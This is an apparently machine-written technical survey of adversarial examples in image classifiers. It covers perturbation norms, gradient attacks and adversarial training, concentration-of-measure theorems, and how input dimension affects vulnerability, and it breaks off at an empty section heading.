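# Dimensionality and adversarial vulnerability: the theories and what they predict for larger models

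## What adversarial examples are and how their size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would judge it as before. In the standard illustration, GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then moved the picture's colour values up or down by 0.007, which is the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. The change was invisible to the eye, but GoogLeNet now labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

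The harm comes from which pixel values go up and which go down, a pattern that Goodfellow and his co-authors computed from the network itself. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, but the chosen ones all push the network's output the same way. There are many of them, because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers and an attacker may adjust every one. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that researchers have had a strong sense since the first papers that a model's vulnerability is related to the dimension of its inputs. Some theorems cover every possible classifier, given certain assumptions about the data, yet people are far less affected by the same pictures. Before asking whether dimension is to blame, one has to settle what counts as an adversarial example, how to measure the change, and which dimension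 is meant.

### Two origins

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a label they had chosen, and got AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, to label a range of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Their search took too much computation to produce such images in bulk. One altered image often fooled several networks, including networks with a different design or different training pictures. Simple, shallow classifiers had the same weakness.

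Security researchers had already encountered the problem in spam filtering, where spammers disguise telltale words and filter designers respond. Biggio and Roli's history of the field, *Wild Patterns* (2017), cites a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments as one sign that the subject was well established before 2014. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, also from this community, described an attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), first presented at a conference in 2013. The attacker starts from an input that the classifier handles correctly and follows the gradient of the classifier's score (the direction in which the score changes fastest), staying within a maximum distance of the starting point. The researchers demonstrated this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s in images of 784 grey values each. They altered the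 total grey level by 10 units per step, up to a limit of 5,000, or about six grey levels per pixel out of 255. The classifier then labelled a 3 as a 7. They used the same method to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors.

In that work, distance represented the attacker's effort, such as the number of words a spammer can change before the message stops making sense. With images, it usually represents how visible the change is, which is harder to put into a formula.

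### Norms and budgets

Write x for an input made up of n numbers, and δ for the change an attacker adds to it. Most work on images measures δ in one of two ways:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

*It Is All About Data*, a 2023 survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, also lists L0, which counts the values that changed, and L1, which adds up the absolute changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in the norm the experimenter has chosen.

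The two main norms, L∞ and L2, allow different kinds of changes to an image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 8/255, a common L∞ budget, gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing only three values from 0 to 1 gives an L2 norm of about 1.73. Both changes fit within an L2 budget of 1.74, but the second exceeds an L∞ budget of 8/255.

### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

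Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label y. A gradient attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The one-step version, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced as the fast gradient sign method, is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value increases. Under an L∞ budget, each value can move by up to ε regardless of the others, so if the loss is close to linear near x, the most damaging choice is to move every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Under an L2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient, making larger changes to the values that affect the loss most.

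Real networks are only roughly linear near an input, so a single long step can miss an adversarial example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many short steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and moves back to the nearest permitted point whenever the total change to the input exceeds the size limit.

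The same paper gave the usual formulation of adversarial training, the practice of training a model on inputs perturbed to raise its loss. The trainer looks for parameters that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples the attack produces. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version of this training with their one-step attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the training cut a network's error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

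Researchers measure a model's robustness either by fixing a budget and counting errors or by finding the smallest change to each input that fools the model. With a fixed budget, they usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under the strongest attack tried. In 2017, for example, Mądry and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten categories, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. An ordinarily trained network got 95.2% of the unaltered images right and 3.5% of the attacked ones. After adversarial training with PGD, the same design got 87.3% and 45.8%.

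The qualification "strongest attack tried" matters because a weak attack can make a model look safer than it is. When Mądry and colleagues trained the same network against the one-step attack only, it got 95.1% right under that attack and 0.0% under PGD. PGD can also overstate robustness. Their adversarially trained MNIST network seemed to withstand very large L2 changes under PGD, but an attack that used no gradients showed that it was much more brittle. The network had probably learned filters that kept PGD from finding useful gradients. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the true value, unless someone has proved that no better attack exists.

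The attack success rate is the share of correctly handled inputs that an attack turns into errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the relation between the two figures:

robust accuracy = standard accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

where standard accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. The two can disagree about which model is better. Mądry and colleagues also trained a narrower network with PGD, which got 79.4% of clean images and 43.7% of attacked ones right. By the formula, the attack succeeded on about 45% of the images this network had handled correctly, against about 48% for the wide one. Widening the network raised its robust accuracy and also, slightly, the attacker's success rate, because the wide network had more correct answers to lose.

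### Three formal definitions

All of this assumes that one can tell when an attack has succeeded. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three different tests in use. Let h(x) be the model's label for an input x, c(x) the true label, and x′ an altered version of x within the budget.

- Changed prediction: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The model gives a different label than it gave before.
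- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model is wrong about the altered input as it now stands.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The model fails to recover the true label of the original.

If no permitted change alters the true label, then c(x′) = c(x), and the error-region and corrupted-instance tests agree. If the model also classifies the original correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and the changed-prediction test agrees with them. Both conditions nearly always hold for an accurate image classifier and an invisible change, so the choice of test makes little difference.

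The first condition fails when the budget is large. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every pixel by up to half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier could recover the label from that. Under the corrupted-instance definition, this still counts as a successful attack.

Diochnos and colleagues also worked out a case where the definitions give very different results. Inputs are strings of random bits, and the true label is 1 only if every bit on a certain list is 1. The model has learned its own list, which may be wrong. Under the changed-prediction test, the average number of bits an attacker must flip is about half the length of the model's list. Under the error-region test, it is at most one more than the length of the shorter list. If the true list has 10 bits and the model's has 100, the model's robustness is about 50 bits under the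 first test and at most 11 under the second. The results differ because a model with a long list almost always answers 0, and an attacker must flip many bits to change that answer but only a few to change the true label to 1, which makes the answer wrong.

The definitions differ most for a perfect model. It has no error region, so no attack can succeed under the error-region definition. Under the other two definitions, it may still be vulnerable if the true classes lie close together. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because only it guarantees that a successful attack causes a mistake. However, proofs that use this definition apply only to models that already make some errors.

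### What "dimension" and "scale" can refer to

In the theories, dimension most often means ambient dimension, the number n of values in an input. This is 784 for an MNIST digit, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which real data vary. It is usually far lower, since neighbouring pixels tend to vary together and most arrangements of pixels look like static. Replacing each pixel of a digit with a block of four identical pixels quadruples the ambient dimension without changing the intrinsic dimension, but an attacker can then change the four copies independently.

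An attacker's freedom to change the input can be limited. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* kept the images at 150,528 values but confined the attack to a subspace, a smaller set of directions. The number of directions open to the attacker therefore need not match the size of the input or the variety of the data.

"Scale" is just as ambiguous, since it can refer to the number of parameters in a model, the number of training examples or the amount of computation, none of which is a property of the input. When Mądry and colleagues made the layers of their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider, they multiplied its parameters and left the input at 3,072 values. Their adversarial training used seven attack steps for each update of the network, so each update took roughly eight gradient computations instead of one, with no additional parameters or images. Developers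 building a larger model commonly increase parameters, data and computation together, and sometimes image resolution too, so we can't tell from a change in robustness alone which increase was responsible.

### Comparing changes across input sizes

Any comparison between small and large images needs a rule for what counts as the same amount of change. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from a fixed change per value. If every one of n values moves by ε∞, the L2 norm of the whole change is

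ε₂ = ε∞ · √n.

The L2 norm therefore grows with the size of the image even when each pixel changes no more than before. Mean squared distortion, which is the squared L2 norm divided by n, stays at ε∞² whatever the image size. The table applies this to a change of 8/255 in every value, then shows how far each value could move if the L2 budget stayed at 1.74.

| Image | Values (n) | L2 norm of 8/255 everywhere | Mean squared distortion | Even change per value at L2 = 1.74 |
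|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.88 | 0.00098 | 15.8/255 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.00098 | 8/255 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.00098 | 1.1/255 |
| 400 × 400, colour | 480,000 | 21.7 | 0.00098 | 0.6/255 |

An L2 budget large enough to change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by eight grey levels can change every value in a 224-pixel-square photograph by only about one. At 400 pixels square, the change per value is less than one grey level, which is too small for an 8-bit file to store. A fixed L2 budget therefore restricts the attacker more as resolution rises, which is why Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, treat larger L2 budgets as normal for larger images. The greatest possible L2 distance between two images also grows with resolution, since it equals √n for images with n values scaled from 0 to 1.

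The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of vegetable seeds at several resolutions and recorded the mean squared distortion needed to fool each one on 90% of the images. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, with a denoising step in front of it, the distortion fell from 0.0000711 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.0000176 at 400 by 400. By this measure, the larger images were about four times easier to attack. Converted to L2, the same two results are 0.93 and 2.9, so the attacker needed a change about three times as large. The L2 figure rose because the number of values in each image grew by a factor of 39, while the mean squared distortion fell only by a factor of about four.

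The right reading depends on what people can see. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues favour a fixed change per value, partly because it keeps the ratio of picture to noise the same at every image size, and so could plausibly match a constant threshold of human perception. They add that finding a norm that matches human perception would need separate research.

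## Concentration of measure and the theorems that cover every classifier

Several theorems limit the robustness of every classifier, whatever its design, size or training. They rest on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point lies close to any set of substantial probability. If a model mislabels a substantial set of inputs, or just labels them differently from the rest, a small change can move most other inputs into that set.

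### Widening half a sphere

The unit sphere in n dimensions consists of all points at distance 1 from the centre, so the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1. For a point picked at random, each squared coordinate averages 1/n, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. That is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.018 in 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the sphere's surface therefore lies within a few hundredths of a radius of the equator, the set of points whose first coordinate is zero, whereas much of the surface of an ordinary globe lies far from its equator.

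Now take the northern half and add every point within 0.1 of it, measured along the surface. On a globe of radius 1, this raises the northern share from 50% to 55%. In 3,072 dimensions, the added strip extends past the equator by more than five times the size of a typical coordinate, so it takes in almost the whole southern half. For a half sphere widened by ε, Shafahi and colleagues use a known lower bound on the share covered:

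1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the part left over is at most 1.3 ten-millionths of the surface.

The starting region can be any half of the sphere's surface, however irregular. The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere shows that a hemisphere grows least of all such regions when widened. A region made of thousands of scattered patches would grow faster. The argument therefore works for any classifier, however strangely it divides up the inputs.

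### The theorem for data on a sphere

Shafahi and colleagues turned this geometry into a limit on robustness. Suppose the inputs of some class c lie on the sphere, and let V be the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the whole surface. A cap of V = 1,000,000 lets the class crowd into as little as a millionth of the sphere. Suppose also that the classifier gives the label c to no more than half the sphere, a condition that at most one label can break. The proof then takes four steps:

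1. The inputs to which the classifier gives some other label cover at least half the sphere.
2. Widened by ε, this region covers all but a share s of the sphere, where s is at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).
3. An input of class c is safe only if the classifier labels it c and gives the same label to everything within ε. Safe inputs therefore lie outside the widened region and cover at most s.
4. The class may be denser in the safe area than elsewhere, but never more than V times as dense as an even spread. At most V · s of its inputs are safe.

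The remaining points in the class, a share of at least 1 − V · s, are each either already misclassified or within ε of an adversarial example.

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, a density cap of V = 1 means that at most 1.3 inputs in ten million are both correctly classified and not vulnerable. This result is less impressive than it looks, because a class with V = 1 is spread evenly over the whole sphere. A classifier that gives the class's label to at most half the sphere therefore gets at least half of the class wrong even without an attack. Such a classifier can label a class perfectly only if the cap is at least 2. With a cap of a million, the theorem still guarantees that at least 86.6% of the class is misclassified or vulnerable. A step of 0.1 is short, since two random points on this sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

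The guarantee holds only for caps up to about 7.4 million. But s falls very quickly as the budget grows, so at ε = 0.15 the theorem holds for caps up to about 10¹⁵.

The proof doesn't depend on the classifier making mistakes, so the theorem also covers a perfect classifier. But the theorem doesn't require the true label to stay the same when the input changes. If a perfect classifier gives a nearby point a different label, that point either belongs to another class or lies where no class has any data. In the first case, a person would change the label too.

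### The version for images

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube rather than a sphere, and no single shape grows least in a cube. Shafahi and colleagues therefore used the normal distribution, under which the set that grows least is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a normally distributed point gives a uniformly distributed point in the cube, and it shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. Widening a set in the cube therefore makes it grow at least as much as a half-space of the same initial size would grow under the normal distribution if widened by about 2.5 times the distance.

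With U for the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube, the share that is misclassified or vulnerable under an L2 budget of ε is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noticed that its proof gives only π. At ε = 2, the misprint makes the safe share look almost 290,000 times smaller than the proof allows. With the right exponent, an L2 budget of 2 and a cap of a million give a guarantee of 72%. In a CIFAR-10 image, that budget allows every value to change by about nine grey levels.

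The number of values n does not appear in this bound, but it enters if we hold the mean squared distortion γ fixed, because then ε² = nγ and the safe share shrinks like exp(−πnγ). This helps the attacker only if U grows more slowly than the safe share shrinks, and U can grow very fast. If the images of a class use only 99.5% of the range of each value, U is already at least 4.9 million for 3,072 values.

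Under L∞, the bound is nearly useless, falling below zero at the common budget of 8/255 even for U = 1. Consider a classifier that depends only on whether a single pixel value is above one half. An attacker who can move that value by 8/255 changes the classification of only about 6% of the points in the cube, and changing the other 3,071 values has no effect. A theorem about every classifier must hold for this one too. Shafahi and colleagues note that such sets make their L∞ result close to the best possible. On the sphere, the same classifier would be easy to fool because every coordinate is already tiny.

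The L∞ guarantee is somewhat stronger when the classifier gives a label to only a small part of the cube. If a class evenly fills a thousandth of the cube, and the classifier gives its label to at most a thousandth, a sharper form of the bound shows that at least 23% of the class is misclassified or vulnerable at 8/255. The guarantee is much stronger for an attacker who can change a few values by any amount. With a density cap of 1,000, over 99% of the class is either already misclassified or can be made so by changing 200 of the 3,072 values.

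### An experiment with two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a task for which they knew the correct label of every possible input. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, spread evenly over two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it classified 10 million new points from each sphere without error. They then attacked the network with PGD, keeping each altered point on its own sphere so that its true label could not change and it remained an ordinary input. The attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated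 the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

The adversarial examples in this experiment were as typical as any other input, although some researchers had proposed that such examples never occur in real data.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried a simpler network, whose decision rule reduces to 500 coefficients. After rotating the input, the network compares α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² with 1, so its boundary is an ellipsoid. It classifies every point correctly if and only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. When trained on 50 million points, it reached a perfect solution, with no adversarial examples. When trained on one million, it also made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than 300 of the 500 coefficients were outside that range.

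A network can be this wrong and still pass the test because a random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too high cancel out those that are too low. An attacker moves the point in the directions where the coefficients are wrong. High dimension put the errors close to other points, but they were avoidable, since the network had a perfect setting. Ordinary training doesn't reliably remove them because it lowers the average loss. When the researchers started training from the perfect setting, adversarial examples were back after 1,000 steps.

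The same paper links test error to distance. Suppose a model gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are farthest from everything else, on average, if they form a single round cap at one pole. In many dimensions, one coordinate of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap that holds a share μ begins at a height of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Most points lie close to the equator, and the greatest possible mean distance to an error is therefore about

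d ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and measured each network's error rate and distance to the nearest error during training. All came close to the limit, so they were almost as robust as their error rates allowed, but they still had errors near most inputs.

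### Other kinds of data

Three more papers from 2018 extend the argument beyond spheres and cubes.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that the data come from a generator, a function that turns d independent, normally distributed numbers into an image. If the generator is smooth, a small change in those hidden numbers makes only a small change in the image. Let L be its Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the image can change. For any classifier that gives no label to more than half the images, the share of images with a differently labelled image within η is at least

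1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. With suitable scaling, a typical image has a length of about √d, so the change is relatively small when d is large and L is not. The result depends on the number of hidden values, which is closer to the intrinsic dimension of the data, and not on the number of pixels. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that if two classifiers agree on nearly all images, at least one small change to most images alters the answers of both. This would help explain why one altered image can fool several networks.

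This theorem applies to people as well as networks. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if small changes cannot fool human vision, no generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images. Using a generator with 100 hidden values for CIFAR-10, they calculated that a change of 10% of an image's length is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. A change of only 0.02% was enough to fool an ordinary network, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. Most of these networks' weakness therefore does not follow from the theorem.

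*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) assumes no particular geometry, only that the inputs come from a concentrated space. Suppose a model errs on 1% of inputs, and suppose that widening any set that covers half the space by a certain distance makes it cover more than 99%. If widening the error region by that distance left it covering less than half the space, the inputs outside it would cover more than half, and widening those by the same distance would reach some of the errors. That is impossible, because those inputs are all farther than that from every error. So the first widening covers at least half the space, and a second covers nearly all of it. Because the argument is so general, it gives a looser estimate of the distance to an error. For inputs made of n independent parts, the attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of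 them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that, for such inputs, an attacker can find the errors in time polynomial in n, as long as the error rate is not negligible.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assumes that each class satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, a condition on how its probability spreads out. Normal distributions, uniform distributions on spheres, and smooth transformations of either satisfy it. Most of a class becomes vulnerable once the L2 budget exceeds roughly σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), where σ is the class's natural noise level and μ is the model's error rate on it. On the unit sphere σ is about 1/√n, which recovers the formula of Gilmer and colleagues.

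Dohmatob also states an L∞ version, with a threshold smaller by a factor of √n. This version can't be right for every classifier. If inputs are normally distributed and a model errs only when the first value is more than 2.33σ above average, its error rate is 1%. A typical input needs a change of about 2.33σ in that one value to cause an error, however many other values there are.

| Result | What it assumes about the data | Must the model make errors? |
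|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over a sphere | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Yes |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies Talagrand's inequality | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Limited density on a sphere or in a cube | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with many hidden values | No |

The results marked "yes" begin by widening the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, which a perfect model doesn't have.

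### Why random noise does so little harm

If errors are so close, one might expect random changes to run into them all the time. They rarely do, and the reason is again the dimension. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an input at distance ε from a flat decision boundary and add noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ. The chance of crossing the boundary is at most

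½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

If the ball's radius is ten times the distance to the boundary, about 43% of random changes cross the boundary in three dimensions, but at most one in ten million do in 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all directions in such a high-dimensional space run almost parallel to the boundary, so even a long random step makes little progress towards it.

Sutton and colleagues compared adversarial and random changes on real networks. For pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, an attack succeeded on 90% of test images. They gave each of those images 2,000 random changes, up to five times as long as the successful attack, and only 2.6% of the images were misclassified even once. With random changes up to ten times as long, the figure was 41%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded on 94% of the images, while random changes caused errors on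 only 2.5%.

The trend fits the theory, but the numbers don't fit a single flat boundary. For CIFAR-10 at ten times the length, it would give at most about 0.02%, not 41%. Near many of these images, the boundary must bend towards the image, or there must be errors in other directions.

With enough noise, a model's error rate can still be used to estimate how close the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in an image. If the boundary is flat and the model errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, the nearest error is −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) away from the clean image. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23. The noise typically has length σ√n, or 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, so random noise must be about 24 times as long as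 the shortest harmful change to cause 1% errors. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio is 167.

Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most images lay close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. In one example, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and PGD found one at 0.189.

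They also proved a result that needs no assumptions about natural images, because its only randomness is the noise the experimenter adds. If any model misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an input the model misclassifies. The networks they tested were already close to this limit, so networks like them cannot become much more robust around noisy images without misclassifying fewer of them. The theorem does not cover robustness around clean images.

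The two groups got different results from training on noisy images. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to attacks, though less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy.

### What a better model would gain

In the formula d ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, a model's size, design and training data matter only through its error rate μ, so a larger model should be more robust exactly to the extent that it makes fewer mistakes. The table gives d, the greatest mean distance to an error on a sphere of radius 1.

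| Error rate | Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) | n = 500 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.0060 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.138 | 0.056 | 0.0080 |
| 1.6 in a million | 4.65 | 0.208 | 0.084 | 0.0120 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 0.268 | 0.108 | 0.0155 |

The gains are very slow. To double the distance from its value at a 1% error rate, a model has to cut its errors about 6,000-fold, to 1.6 in a million. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples n, which halves the distance again. (This holds for a fixed radius. If the length of the inputs grows like √n, as it does for images, the L2 distance stays the same and the change per value shrinks.)

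The prediction fails for real images. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits and is as far as possible from the rest. A half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most gave a mean distance of 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the mean distance to an error was only 1.3, so its robustness could grow about fivefold before test error set any limit. Adversarial training can raise robustness without lowering test error, as it did for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. That could not happen on the spheres, where networks are already near the limit.

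The error rate on noisy images is a better guide to adversarial robustness. Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood more noise before its error rate reached 1%, and that this accounted for most of its gain in robustness around noisy images. Several failed defences, which had only made gradients harder to find, did not improve accuracy on noisy images. Larger models should therefore become more robust to the extent that they make fewer errors on noisy images, and better accuracy on clean test images alone would be weak evidence of greater robustness.

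### The premises

The theorems hold only under these conditions, and not all of them need every one:

- The inputs spread out enough for concentration to take hold. Depending on the theorem, this means a limited density, Talagrand's inequality, or a smooth generator with many hidden values. Whether photographs meet any of these conditions is a matter for measurement.
- The model makes some errors on the data, or else no single label takes up more than half of the space.
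- The change leaves the true label as it was. The theorems that cover perfect models don't guarantee this.
- The budget limits the L2 norm or the number of changed values. In the cube, the guarantees for L∞ are weak.
- The model gives every input a label. If it may answer "don't know", the regions with labels can be small and far apart, although an attacker can then still push inputs into the "don't know" region.
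- The attacker can find the errors. Most of the theorems prove only that they exist.

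## Linearity and the growth of gradients with input size

Concentration of measure explains why most inputs have errors nearby, but not why an attacker can find them so easily, often with a single gradient. It also attributes the weakness to the data, although people cope well with the same pictures. Another explanation attributes it to the network, whose output depends a little on every input value. When there are many values, tiny effects in the same direction add up. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this in 2014 in response to the suggestion that deep networks are vulnerable because they are extremely nonlinear.

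### Many small changes that add up

Take a single artificial neuron that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Its output is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the output changes by w·δ. The best attack under an L∞ budget again moves every value by the full ε, here up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The output then rises by

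ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight. The budget limits each value separately, so twice as many values allow twice the damage, and no single pixel changes more than before.

The argument does not depend on the network being deep, and simple models do fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is one such neuron with its output converted to a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after a one-step attack with a budget of 0.25. That change is visible, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank. The researchers also moved a digit along the attack direction and found that a deep network's scores changed nearly linearly, with wrong answers persisting over a wide range of step sizes.

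Linearity could also explain why one altered image fools several models, since models that learn the same task from similar data may end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The agreement was 54.3% with a radial basis function network, which is less linear because it responds strongly only near certain stored points. Averaging the outputs of twelve deep networks hardly helped, as an attack on all twelve still caused errors on 91.1% of the digits.

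### Why the growth follows the square root

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that m normally depends on n. Networks start training with random weights, and engineers choose smaller ones for neurons with more inputs, so that signals neither explode nor fade from layer to layer. For a single linear neuron, the usual variance is 1/n. A typical weight is then about 1/√n in size, and for normally distributed weights the average size is 0.8/√n. The attack therefore raises the output by

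ε · m · n ≈ 0.8 · ε · √n.

The table compares this with weights fixed at the size that suits 784 inputs. The input values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the budget is 0.01.

| Values (n) | Fixed weights: typical output | Fixed weights: change under attack | Shrinking weights: typical output | Shrinking weights: change under attack | Outputs whose sign the attack can flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
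| 784 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 34% |
| 150,528 | 13.9 | 42.9 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 99.8% |

With the shrinking weights, randomly moving each input value up or down by 0.01 would typically change the output by only 0.01, whatever the input size.

The correction matters less than it seems to, because the ratio of the change under attack to the typical output grows in proportion to √n for both kinds of weights, as the last column shows. With fixed weights, the change grows in proportion to n and the typical output in proportion to √n.

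The L2 length of the change needed to fool the neuron stays about the same as n grows. The most damaging change of length ε₂ changes the output by ε₂ times the length of w, and w has a length of about 1 at any n, so a change of length about 1 is enough to cancel a typical output. The input has a length of about √n, so this change is about 1/√n of the input's length, or 1.8% for 3,072 values and 0.26% for 150,528.

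### From one neuron to a deep network

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, so an L∞ attack raises the loss, to a first approximation, by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this sum grows with √n in a wide class of untrained networks, including convolutional ones, which slide small filters across the image. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero.

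The proof follows the paths of connections from an input value to an output. The derivative of the output with respect to that value is the sum of the paths' contributions. A path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron on it is active, and zero otherwise. In ReLU networks, a neuron with k inputs usually starts with weights of variance 2/k, and it is active about half the time. Each neuron on a path therefore multiplies the path's average squared contribution by 2/k · ½ = 1/k.

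A walk can start at the output and move backwards, choosing one of the k incoming connections at random at each neuron. The probability that it takes a particular path is the same product of factors 1/k. Every walk ends at some input value, so the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1, and so do the average squared derivatives. The gradient of each output therefore has a length of about 1, however wide or deep the network is. Its n entries are each about 1/√n in size, so their absolute values add up to about √n.

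The theorem doesn't cover residual connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past one or more layers, though Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principle to apply. Average pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values with their mean, is an exception. It gives each of k values a weight of 1/k, much less than the usual 1/√k. In theory, a network that reduced the image only by average pooling would be no more vulnerable at high resolution than at low. In tests on CIFAR-10, average pooling made networks more robust with almost no loss of accuracy. But training raised their gradients to about ten times the predicted size, so robustness improved less than it should have in theory.

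### Training on enlarged images

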